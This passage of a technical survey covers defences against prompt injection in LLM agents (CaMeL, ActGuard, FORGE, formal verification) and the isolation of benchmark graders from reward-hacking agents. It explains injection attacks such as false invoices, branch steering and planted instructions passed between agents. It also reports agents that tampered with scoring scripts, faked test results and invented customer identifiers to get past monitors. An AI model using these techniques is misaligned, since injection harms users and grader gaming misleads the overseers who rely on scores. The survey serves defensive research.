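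In one of two adaptive tests by Wang and colleagues, the attacker repeated the malicious passage many times to fill the five places in the search results. The attack success rate didn't rise, because a passage that escaped one audit could trigger another at the next action. But the agent used up its attempts on repairs and completed fewer tasks, so an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working may succeed.

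In the other test, the attacker added text telling the verifier to judge the passage harmless. The ASR fell from 2.1% to 1.6% with GPT-5-mini as verifier and stayed at 2.3% with Gemini. This is encouraging because the verifier reads the attacker's words, but the test used a single fixed message that nobody revised after it failed. In both tests, the attack contained an explicit instruction to the agent, which is what the verifier looks for. Neither test included an attack that supplies only false information and gives no instructions.

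### From two models to CaMeL

PlanGuard and ActGuard both let an agent read untrusted text and then check what it does. An older approach keeps the text away from the model that chooses the actions. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two models, with ordinary software called the controller between them. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller stores the text and gives the privileged model only a name for it.

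If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email as VAR1, have the quarantined model summarise it as VAR2, and show VAR2 to the user. The privileged model never reads the email or the summary, so nothing in them can make it call another tool. Willison still called the solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and a single mistake that lets such text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

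The design also has a gap, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

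*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) finds the same limit in any agent that sets its steps in advance. Planted text can't add a step, but it can still change the contents of an email.

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL to close this gap. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, the quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text, and an interpreter runs the program. The interpreter also records where each value came from. If the program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* inherits the origins of both:

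origins(z) = origins(x) ∪ origins(y)

An address that the quarantined model took from an email still counts as coming from that email, even if the program uses it many steps later. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' origins against a policy. The policy might let the program read mail at any time but send mail only to addresses the user already trusts. For any other address, the interpreter can ask the user.

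No language model takes part in this check, so an attacker can't get past it by persuading a model. The interpreter both runs the program and checks it, so the intervention component and the verifier are in one piece of software. That is less worrying than with a neural verifier because the interpreter follows fixed rules, provided it tracks the origins of values correctly. Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that it sometimes doesn't, and that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe one gap, where untrusted text decides which branch of the program runs and a value that depends on that choice may still count as trusted.

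### What CaMeL costs on AgentDojo

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by other researchers mostly support this for security, but they found a large loss in usefulness. Wang and colleagues compared it with their own system on an agent running GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 36.6% | 33.9% |
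| CaMeL | 24.7% | 23.7% | 0.0% |
| ActGuard | 68.0% | 59.9% | 0.4% |

Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but other groups found the same pattern. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences and reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of five models. In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026), CaMeL also completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than the alternatives.

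GPT-4o-mini is weak by current standards, and CaMeL's planner has the difficult job of writing a working program without seeing any of the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better planners therefore seem to reduce this loss. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the program could not add a step when the data showed that one was needed. The researchers also had to document the format of every tool's output, since a planner can't write code to read a result without knowing its layout.

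The same tests show that AgentDojo's standard attacks now reveal little. In a version that divides the work among several agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, because stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. Even with its origin policies switched off, CaMeL reduced the average ASR across the five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. A fixed program alone was nearly enough to stop the attacks, which suggests that they mostly require an extra action and seldom depend on changing an argument.

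The last 0.2% came from the boundaries between agents. In a separate demonstration, one CaMeL agent asked a second to notify a colleague and included a database summary that contained a planted instruction. The second agent treats whatever it receives from the first as its user's instruction, so its planner read the planted text and added a step that sent the data to an outsider, even though both agents had followed CaMeL's rules. Claude Code has the same weakness when one agent delegates to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this weakness by sending instructions and data through separate channels and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output, after which no attack succeeded.

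### Paying an invoice

The three designs are easiest to compare on one request, "Pay the invoice in the latest email." The user has not stated the amount or the account, so the agent has to take both from a stranger's text. The email might be legitimate, it might contain a genuine invoice and a planted instruction to forward the user's files, or it might contain an ordinary-looking invoice that an attacker wrote with their own account number.

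Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email. PlanGuard's planner has access only to the request, so it can list reading the email and making a payment, but it has to leave the account blank or guess. If the agent tries to forward files, PlanGuard blocks it because no such tool is on the list. If the agent tries to pay, the tool is on the list but the arguments don't match, so the intent verifier decides. The verifier doesn't have access to the invoice, and its only information about the account comes from the agent. It can approve a payment to whatever account the agent names, or refuse and leave the bill unpaid. Gong and Deng list this case as a limitation and plan to extract the missing values with fixed rules.

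ActGuard does look at the invoice. When the agent calls the tool that fetches the email, it predicts, before seeing the contents, that it will make a payment next. If it tries to forward files instead, ActGuard searches for the passage that led to that choice. If the verifier recognises the passage as malicious, ActGuard masks it and lets the agent choose again. If the agent tries to pay, ActGuard finds the passage containing the account number and shows it to the verifier. But the verifier's instructions give payment details on a bill as an example of harmless content, so an invoice that names the attacker's account gets through along with the honest ones.

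CaMeL's planner would write a program along these lines:

```
email = read_latest_email()
bill = ask_quarantined("Find the amount and the account", email)
pay(bill.amount, bill.account)
```

The program has no step that forwards files, so planted text can't make it forward any. The account number comes from the email, and the interpreter records that source. If a policy allows payments only to trusted accounts, the interpreter stops and prompts the user. Without a policy, it makes the payment.

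| Design | Planted instruction to forward files | Honest invoice | Invoice with the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard | Blocks the action | Depends on a verifier that cannot see the invoice | Depends on the same verifier, with no better evidence |
| ActGuard | Masks the passage if the verifier recognises it | Pays | Probably pays |
| CaMeL with a policy | The program has no such step | Asks the user, unless the account is already trusted | Asks the user |
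| CaMeL without a policy | The program has no such step | Pays | Pays |

All three designs handle the planted instruction well, but none can distinguish the honest invoice from the false one by itself. CaMeL with a policy comes closest because it detects that the account number came from a stranger, but it leaves the decision to a user who may have no more information than the agent. Willison and CaMeL's developers worry that people who see many such questions will approve them all, and the behaviour of Anthropic's paid testers supports this concern.

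The false invoice is a realistic attack. Ma and colleagues built an automated attacker whose only feedback is whether each attempt succeeds. In one successful attack, it redirected a payment by altering the billing details in a document. The altered details passed a stand-alone injection detector because nothing in them read like an instruction.

### Why a plan made in advance is too strict or too loose

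The problem with the invoice arises because the planner chooses the allowed actions before seeing the content. Let a*(I, C) be the right action for request *I* when the agent finds content *C*, and let A(I) be the set of actions the plan allows, which depends only on the request. For the agent to succeed on all honest content, A(I) must include a*(I, C) for every honest *C*. But an attacker who can write *C*, and whose text is indistinguishable from honest content, can then obtain any action in that set. If the builder makes the set smaller, some honest tasks fail.

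This problem gets worse as the request leaves more open. Ma and colleagues sort tasks into three groups. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies everything, so the plan can allow exactly one action and the agent can still finish the task. "Pay the bill in this file" specifies the action but not the amount or payee, so the plan has to allow many different payments. "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" doesn't specify even the action, so a plan that always let the agent finish would have to permit nearly anything.

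Attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vaguer. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the standard AgentDojo attack worked in 43.3% of cases where the request was fully stated, 63.9% where it left details open and 87.5% where it left the action open. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, but the three groups ranked in the same order with another model and with several weak defences. Defences that restrict the agent's actions kept the attack success rate at 11% or less in every group, even when the attacker adapted. They did this partly by limiting the agent to reading on many of the open-ended tasks, which is safe but prevents it from doing the work.

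AgentDojo makes much of the problem hard to see. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing the data. For the rest, a planner can predict the sequence of tools from the request. But 36 of the 57 tasks that Ma and colleagues classified leave at least one of the tools' arguments open. A defence that fixes the tools and pays little attention to the arguments can therefore do well on AgentDojo, especially against an attack that asks for an extra action.

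Li and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, where every task requires replanning. With each of the four models in their main comparison, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. They attribute the failure to its fixed program. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it would need extensive policies written for each group of tasks, so the set-up may explain some of the failure. Whatever the cause, a verifier that blocks everything would get the same result. Dongol (2026) points out in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that such a verifier would satisfy even that paper's formal definition of security.

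Adding branches to a fixed plan makes it more flexible. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the two-model design to agents that operate ordinary desktop programs, where nobody can predict exactly what the screen will show. The basic version managed only short tasks such as changing a font size. When the planner prepared for many possible screens in advance, the agent closed a 40% gap in task completion, counting the best of three attempts. But what appears on the screen determines which branch runs, so an attacker who controls part of the screen can choose among the branches, and each one added to handle an unexpected screen gives the attacker another option. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and note that CaMeL's guarantee permits it.

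ActGuard doesn't hold its agent to a fixed plan, which is why the agent could finish nearly half of AgentDyn's tasks. But both the agent and the verifier read the attacker's text, so ActGuard's security depends on a language model's judgement and is not guaranteed.

A builder can sometimes avoid the choice by finding evidence that the attacker did not write. For the invoice, that could be a list of approved suppliers or the account that the user paid last month. The gate can then allow a payment whose amount comes from the email if the account matches the record. This works for a regular electricity bill, but not for a supplier's first invoice or a to-do list that anybody can edit. In those cases, the system has to ask someone or refuse.

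## Enforcing fixed rules in ordinary code and proving that they hold

Most of the verifiers described so far are language models or classifiers, and an attacker can search for wording that they misjudge. CaMeL's interpreter avoids this because its check doesn't use a model. A builder can also keep models out of the check without using CaMeL's fixed plans. The agent can choose its steps as it goes, but it can affect the outside world only through a small program that compares each proposed action with fixed rules. The program might allow connections only to listed network addresses, or refuse any payment that would push the agent's total spending over a limit.

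Such a program is deterministic, meaning the same action and records always produce the same verdict. It doesn't interpret text, so its rules can use only facts such as the tool, the recipient, the amount and what happened earlier.

What happened earlier is often decisive. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a monitor whose rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases. One of their rules stops an agent from leaking secrets at a stranger's request:

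```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE blocks action *a* if all three conditions on the right hold. Other rules define those conditions, such as the rule that an event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document, opens a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. FORGE finds both the document and the file in the email's history and blocks the email, without determining whether the document contained an instruction. It would also block a legitimate email with the same history. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues found FORGE about as secure as other methods that track data flow, and the agent completed more tasks with FORGE.

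### Containment verification

FORGE's guarantee depends on its monitor working correctly. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) tried to prove that the software that carries out an agent's actions works correctly. They studied PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, using Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about code.

The proof treats the AI model as a procedure that has no body and returns an action. Dafny has no information about how the procedure chooses, so the proof must hold for every action the procedure could return. Each action is one of four fixed kinds, which include reading a file and calling a tool.

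The framework is modelled as a machine that moves from one state to the next. In state *s*, an action *a* produces an event *e* and a new state *s′*. The event is either an effect on the outside world or, if the framework rejects the action, no effect at all. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true for permitted steps and false for forbidden ones. Moon and Varshney describe two such machines, a simple one that serves as the specification and a detailed one that follows PocketFlow's main loop. The proof has three parts:

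1. Every step of the simple machine satisfies the policy, whatever action arrives.
2. The two machines start in matching states.
3. Whenever their states match, each step of the detailed machine corresponds to a step of the simple one with the same action, leaves the states matching, and satisfies the policy if the simple machine's step does.

By induction, the detailed machine satisfies the policy at every step of every possible sequence of actions. Dafny then translates the verified code into the Python that runs.

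### One rule, from a sentence to a check

One of PocketFlow's rules is that the agent may use only approved tools. To state this formally, let *Allowed* be the set of approved tools and calls(sᵢ) the list of tools that the framework has run by step *i*. The rule becomes:

for every step i and every tool t in calls(sᵢ), t ∈ Allowed

In simplified form, the code that enforces it is:

```
if tool in allowed:
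    run(tool)
    calls.append(tool)
```

The list is empty at the start, so the rule holds. Suppose the rule holds after *i* steps and the model outputs a request for a tool. If the tool is approved, the list grows by one approved tool. If not, the list stays the same. The rule therefore holds after step *i* + 1 in both cases.

This proof doesn't depend on which model requested the tool. A more capable model still has to choose from the same options, and the proof covers all of them, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve. A classifier's measured success rate doesn't provide the same guarantee, because it reflects only the attacks that someone tried.

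The guarantee may still become less useful as models become more capable, because they can do more harm with the actions they are allowed and are better at finding flaws in the software that the proof doesn't cover. Moon and Varshney reply that engineers can find and repair those flaws however capable the model is. That is true, but the engineers would have to find them before the model does.

### The assumption that nothing bypasses the check

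The theorem applies to a running system only if every effect the agent can have passes through the checked program. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity. If the agent's process can also open a network connection directly, the proof remains valid but doesn't constrain the agent. Reference monitors have the same requirement, that the system invoke the check on every access. Dafny can't prove that this requirement is met, because it concerns everything around the verified program. The theorem also doesn't cover bugs in Python, the operating system or the hardware, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the whole agent in a sandbox.

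A builder also has to trust the policy, Dafny's software, and the code that turns the model's text into an action from the list of allowed actions. That list has to be narrow. If it includes a general command line, the agent can do almost anything with that one tool, and the theorem still holds but gives no useful protection. PocketFlow is an easy case because it has only four kinds of action, and Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks such as LangChain to future work.

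### Deterministic verifiers for a whole process

ElBendary applies fixed checks to a business process instead of to single actions. Each operation has a contract that lists what must be true before and after it. An agent proposes how to do the work, a verifier checks the proposal, the agent acts, and the verifier checks the result against the contract and the logs. The verifiers that check structure are ordinary code. Each serves only one contract, so an attacker who compromises one controls only that operation's checks. The system also resets the agents' working memory after each case, which should stop text planted in one case from affecting the next.

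ElBendary gives the example of an agent that screens résumés. The contract allows the score to depend on skills, experience and certifications but not on protected attributes such as race. Code can check that the agent's record lists only permitted features, but not whether a high score for experience is deserved or whether a permitted feature is a proxy for a protected one.

ElBendary leaves such questions to the models and classifiers that interpret text, which the paper calls the inference layer, and does not guarantee how well they work. A résumé with hidden instructions could therefore still earn a high score, as long as the score arrived in the correct format. ElBendary argues for the architecture informally, assuming that nobody can tamper with the logs, and has not yet tested a prototype.

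### A proved boundary and a measured defence

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system with one proved check and one unproved check, and reports on them separately. Each input's trust level depends only on its source. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web content. Anything derived from several inputs takes the lowest of their levels. A fixed program takes the task from the most trusted instruction and allows an outside action only if the inputs that control that action are trusted enough.

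There are few trust levels, so Shkolnikov could check every combination of inputs up to a certain size. A less trusted source could not change the task or authorise an action in any of the 8,729 combinations. A short mathematical argument extends the result to inputs of any size.

The answer's text can't have the same guarantee, because the model has to read the documents to use them. Shkolnikov has the model first rewrite each less trusted input as plain facts, leaving out any commands, and then labels each input with its trust level. With this method, 94% of injections in a static test on Google's Gemma 4 26B failed to change the answer, up from 27% without it. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

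| | Static test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 0 of 8 attempts | 0 of 12 attempts |
| Injections that failed to change the answer | 94% (88–97%) | 87% (70–95%) |

The adaptive attacker was another model, Gemma 4 31B, which used several families of attack with different amounts of information. The 87% is the worst result for any family. Each family had only 30 scenarios, so about four attacks succeeded in that one. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6% to 13%, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance. Shkolnikov designed the system and was the only person to run the attacks on it, and a more persistent attacker might do better.

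The action tests are even smaller. Alone, 12 failures in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%. The proof is the better reason to trust the boundary, and the tests add only a little evidence that the software behaves as the proof assumes. The static figure comes from checking the labels on eight scenarios without running the model.

The successful injections changed only what the model wrote, such as a haiku instead of a summary in one case. A false answer could do more damage if a person acted on it. The boundary also checks only the inputs that control an action, not the material that the action uses. If a builder treats the account number on an invoice as material, the system could still pay an attacker who wrote a false invoice.

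### A guarantee inside the network

Gupta (2025) claims in *Can AI Keep a Secret?* that a defence called Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV) makes attacks "mathematically impossible" by enforcing trust levels inside the model. In a language model, a mechanism called attention lets the internal state at each token draw on other tokens. CIV gives every token a trust level based on its source, and a cryptographic signature so that nobody can alter the level unnoticed. It then sets the attention between certain pairs of tokens to exactly zero.

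Gupta's main theorem concerns a token *p* that is less trusted than a token *q*:

∂H_q / ∂e_p = 0

Here e_p is the input at *p* and H_q is the final internal state at *q*. The equation means that changing the less trusted token does not affect the more trusted token's state. Gupta reports that in a static test on 346 attack prompts, the attack success rate fell from about 50% to zero, with no false alarms on ten kinds of harmless task. Response time roughly doubled.

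The theorem doesn't protect the answer, which is what an attacker wants to change. Under Gupta's rules, each token the model writes takes the lowest trust level of anything before it. Once a web page is in the input, the answer has the same trust level as the page, so the theorem doesn't stop the page from influencing it.

The theorem also adds little for the operator's instructions. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) explains that each token in current language models can draw only on the tokens before it. The operator's instructions normally come first, so later text couldn't change their internal states even without CIV.

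Gupta's printed formula for the attention rule also contains an error. It stops less trusted tokens from reading more trusted ones, while the theorem needs the opposite. With the printed formula, the answer often couldn't draw on the operator's instructions, which would keep the model from leaking them but also from following them. This may be only a misprint, but with either version the answer can still draw on the attacker's text, so the theorem doesn't explain why all 346 attacks failed. Gupta concedes that CIV doesn't cover attacks between sources at the same trust level. No independent test appears to have been published, so the zero success rate is best treated as an unexplained result from the designer's own static test.

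Zhang and colleagues also label tokens by source, but they train the model to use the labels. Their main change is a learned penalty that reduces how much the answer draws on outside text, a route that CIV leaves open. They report an ASR near zero on four sets of injections, and say that the defence also withstood their own white-box adaptive attacks. A learned penalty gives no guarantee, but blocking outside text completely would prevent the model from summarising a document.

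### What fixed rules cannot express

A rule about recipients, amounts and file names can't express the requirement that an email be truthful. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee for this reason. They argue that many of the most serious harms, such as moving money, deleting files or sending out private data, require an action that a rule can block. This argument is good for actions that are never acceptable, but weaker when acceptability depends on the content, since an email to an approved colleague can still contain a lie.

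Blocking an agent's unsafe actions doesn't ensure that it completes its task correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with two small open models on customer-service tasks. A monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When a check stopped them, they often invented customer identifiers to get past it.

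A monitor can do better by steering the agent to a permitted action than by only refusing. In another study from the survey, Agent-C did this while the model was still writing its tool call. With Agent-C, GPT-5's rule compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### Wrong rules

A program enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. Moon and Varshney's rule for reading files requires every path to begin with the name of the agent's workspace folder. On most operating systems, a path that begins this way can still lead outside the workspace, because it can go up to a parent folder. Unless another part of the system resolves the path first, the agent could read files outside its workspace without violating the rule.

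A rule can also hold only because it applies to nothing. Moon and Varshney used Claude models to write specifications from a template that had a list for tool calls. One agent looked up documents instead, and the template had no list for those. When the Claude models could see the agent's code, they left the tool-call list empty, so the statement that every call on the list was approved was true only because there were no calls. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three automatic checks for bad specifications, although nothing limited which documents the agent could read.

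When the models couldn't see the code, they used the tool-call list for documents, and the rule worked. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to at least one case that can occur, which would catch empty rules but not the problem with file paths. Dantas and colleagues call the broader danger the "completeness illusion", mistaking a proof about one specification for a guarantee that the agent is safe.

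### Translating policies into rules

Most organisations write their policies in ordinary language, which has to be translated into code before it can be enforced this way. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), existing systems typically leave the translation to a language model and don't validate the result. A correct translation would give the same verdict as the original text in every situation, but nobody can check this directly because the original text is ambiguous.

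Dantas and colleagues conclude that translating natural language into a formal language limits everything after it. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's translations of planning problems were well formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. A proof checker can't detect these mistakes, because a formula with the wrong meaning can still be well formed. The survey gives this evidence its lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single benchmark. GPT-4o is also now an old model.

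In another study on translating rules about the order of events, asking the user about ambiguous wording raised accuracy from 44.4% to 86.11%.

Newer results are more encouraging, but the experiments are small. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model turned one policy sentence into a rule in five separate runs, and the final rule passed all six hidden test cases each time. The paper also found that ordinary code is better than a language model at checking whether rules fit together. Code detected every planted structural fault, while models reviewing sets of 64 rules detected a rule that could never apply in only two or three of ten cases.

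It is harder to check that a rule keeps the meaning of the text it came from. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) forced a model's output into a strict format, so the remaining errors were misreadings of the text. The researchers then translated each rule back into ordinary language and compared it with the original sentence, which exposed 26 of 31 errors. A judge from another model family found 24. The missed errors dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording, and a hurried human reviewer could easily miss them too.

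An attacker can also cause translation errors. Dantas and colleagues warn that adversarial text can lead a model to write the wrong specification, and they found no systematic attempts to attack the whole chain from policy to enforcement. If a system writes new rules for each task after reading outside text, an attacker who influences the translation can make the monitor enforce the attacker's rule.

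The builder can prevent this by translating only trusted text, before the agent starts work, and having a person approve the result, as ElBendary requires. This suits a company's standing policies, which change slowly. It is much less practical for rules that depend on each user request, because someone would have to review a new rule every time.

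## Isolating a grader from the agent it grades

Programming tasks avoid most of this translation problem because the rules for judging them are usually code already. Each task comes with tests that run the program and check what it does, and a grader, which serves as the verifier, turns the results into a score. Developers use these scores to compare coding agents and, in reinforcement learning, as the reward that training tries to increase. But a grader has to run a program to test it, and many graders do so in the workspace where the agent wrote it.

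NIST, the US standards agency, warns that reinforcement learning can lead to reward hacking, in which a model settles on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Some reward hacking involves no tampering. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, the most common loophole is finding a solution on the internet.

### Graders within the agent's reach

When a grader shares the agent's workspace, its verdict depends on the tests, the tools that run them, the files they read and the reports they produce. The agent can change all of these, and agents have already exploited each one, as Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues report in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026).

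*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for such weaknesses. BenchJack earned near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. On SWE-bench, where agents must fix real software bugs, adding one nine-line file to the submitted work was enough to get such a score.

Agents also tamper without being told to. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested agents built on two small language models on machine-learning tasks, leaving the scoring script where the agents could edit it. The agents tried to change the scoring in about half the runs. Computing the score with a clean copy of the script kept elsewhere stopped every attempt, but the median run took 25–31% longer. The clean copy did not stop a scripted attacker from reading the test answers during training,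 which required a separate block. Two versions of the agent contributed equal numbers of runs, so the rate of about half could mean that one version always tampered and the other never did.

### An audit of 1,860 tasks

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how common the problem is. They took 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks and told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass them without doing the work. The models, which could not read the graders' code, passed 4,848 times, and a judge model classed 3,632 of those passes (75%) as cheating. The cheats covered 409 tasks (22% of the total), including 47 of the 89 tasks in the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0.

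The number of tasks is less certain than the number of cheats. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) first counted 331 tasks from the same 3,632 cheats, and *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 323 of 1,968. SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, contributed 238 tasks to both the 323 and the 409. The increase came entirely from the Terminal-Bench family, which went from 85 to 171. Since the cheats did not change, the researchers must have changed how they assigned cheats to tasks or how they counted overlapping tasks.

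Many tasks had more than one weakness. One task required a virtual display with three screen sizes, and agents passed it with fake software packages, a fake process or a fake version of the program that reports the sizes. Blocking one of these leaves the other two open, so Zeng and colleagues attack and repair each grader repeatedly.

### Isolation, attack and repair

Zeng and colleagues start by isolating the grader. They run a known-good solution in a throwaway copy of the task's environment and note which files it changes. From these they draft an output list, which names the files the grader may receive from the agent. The grader then runs in a fresh sandbox, built from a clean copy of the environment, and receives only the listed files from the agent. The first list is broad and usually includes the agent's whole working folder. Before going further, they confirm that a model can still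 solve the task in this setup.

Harbor (2026), whose software runs Terminal-Bench, added a similar option in May. It points out that such a grader sees only copied files, so it can't inspect a process the agent left running.

A loop then looks for the remaining weaknesses:

1. A model tries to earn full marks without doing the task. It can read the grader's code and the output list but cannot edit either, and it gets three attempts per round. A judge model decides whether a pass was really a cheat.
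2. A second model studies the successful attack and proposes a repair to the grader, the agent's environment or the output list.
3. A reviewer model rejects the repair if it removes a real check or changes what counts as completing the task.
4. The repaired grader marks a collection of known good solutions and has to pass every one.
5. A model that has seen neither the grader nor a solution does the task honestly, and it too has to pass.

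If a repair fails one of the last three steps, the repairing model gets the reason and tries again. If it passes them all, the attacker targets the repaired grader next. The loop stops after 15 rounds, or earlier if the attacker has no new attacks to try.

On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-Luna both attacks and repairs the graders. Zeng and colleagues use a weaker model here than the ones they later use to test the repaired graders, because they want to know whether today's models can prepare graders for stronger ones. They let the weaker model read the grader's code to make up for its lack of skill.

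The honest solve in step 5 catches mistakes that the replay in step 4 misses. In one task that asked for an image classification program, a repair shortened the output list, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. The fresh solution from step 5 failed because it had put part of its program in a separate file that was no longer on the list. The repairing model put the file back on the list and kept the rest of the repair.

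### What isolation did by itself

Zeng and colleagues tested the graders of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts per task under each condition. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded with Claude Opus 5 as the agent. In guided attacks, the agent received descriptions of eight published exploits.

| Type of attempt | Shared workspace | Isolated grader | After 15 rounds of repair |
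|---|---|---|---|
| Guided attack | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Unguided attack | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Isolation made guided attacks much less successful because all eight published exploits interfere with something in the shared workspace, such as a tool that the grader uses. Once the grader had moved, guided attacks did worse than unguided ones. The fall from 95.4% to 18.3% is close to a static test result, because it reflects attackers who still rely on exploits written for the shared workspace.

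Isolation hardly affected an attacker with white-box access to the grader. With GPT-5.6-Sol as the attacker, the success rate even rose from 82.4% to 89.9% after isolation. Isolation by itself doesn't change which files the grader receives or what the tests fail to check, and an attacker with white-box access can see both.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable estimate. It traces 419 cases of reward hacking and estimates which of them a separate grading environment would have made impossible. It sorts the weaknesses into seven kinds, including four in which the agent sees hidden data, changes the grader, passes it undeclared material or controls where the score comes from. For each of these four, a separate environment closed the routes used in 82–95% of the affected tasks. It closed none of the routes for two other kinds, in which the grader counts a crash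 or similar failure as a pass, or the tests accept work that misses the point of the task. But the estimate comes from replaying old attacks, and most of those agents had no isolated grader to get around. An agent that finds its usual route closed can look for another, as Claude Opus 5 did.

Repair lowered the white-box attacker's success rate much more, though with diminishing returns. The rate fell to 76.8% after two rounds, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. More than half of the drop came in the first two rounds, so running the same loop for longer would probably not bring the rate near zero.

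Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated grader and repairing it once, using the same validation steps. The white-box attacker's success rate after this repair was 83.3%. The single repair cost about a sixth as much as the full loop, so extra computation may explain some of the loop's advantage. The full loop was still cheap, at about $1.45 per task in recorded model charges.

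### One task, repaired several times

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must correct a calculation in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. After isolation, grading ran in a fresh sandbox, but the sandbox still received the agent's whole project folder, and any altered tests in that folder replaced the real ones. The first repair limited the files passed to the grader to the one the agent was supposed to correct, and gave the grader its own tests.

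The agent's file was still code, and the grader had to run it. The next attack used that code to disable a comparison function that the tests relied on. The repairing model wrote a separate function, but a new attack overwrote that one too. The repairing model then moved the comparisons into the tests. Later attacks invented answers for the particular test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early. Further repairs made the grader check the answers independently and confirm that every test had finished.

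Claude Opus 5 was then given the grader's code and attacked the final version three times, failing each time. It succeeded in all three attempts against the version that had been repaired only once, which still used the vulnerable comparison function.

Isolation has to control what the agent passes to the grader as well as where grading happens. Accepting only a short list of outputs keeps out altered tests and tools, but if the agent's work is a program, it can interfere with anything that runs alongside it. Zheng and colleagues found a similar failure in a task that asked for a mathematical proof. The grader rebuilt the project from scratch in isolation, but the agent's file contained a setting that turned off the proof checker, and the agent received full marks.

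### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers repeated the Terminal-Bench experiment, removing one part of the method each time. The attacker in the table is again Claude Opus 5, and the rates are per attempt.

| Version | Guided attack | Unguided attack | Attack with the grader's code | Honest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| No isolation | 82.0% | 33.3% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
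| Output list never changes | 14.1% | 24.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| Loop's attacker cannot read the grader | 15.7% | 25.8% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| No validation of repairs | 4.9% | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Isolation and repair each achieve little against the white-box attacker without the other. Isolation alone lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 3.2 percentage points and repair alone by 6.5, but the two together lowered it by 36.2. In a shared workspace, an agent can undo the repairs by tampering with whatever the grader depends on. Isolation without repair leaves the original weak tests and the generous output list in place.

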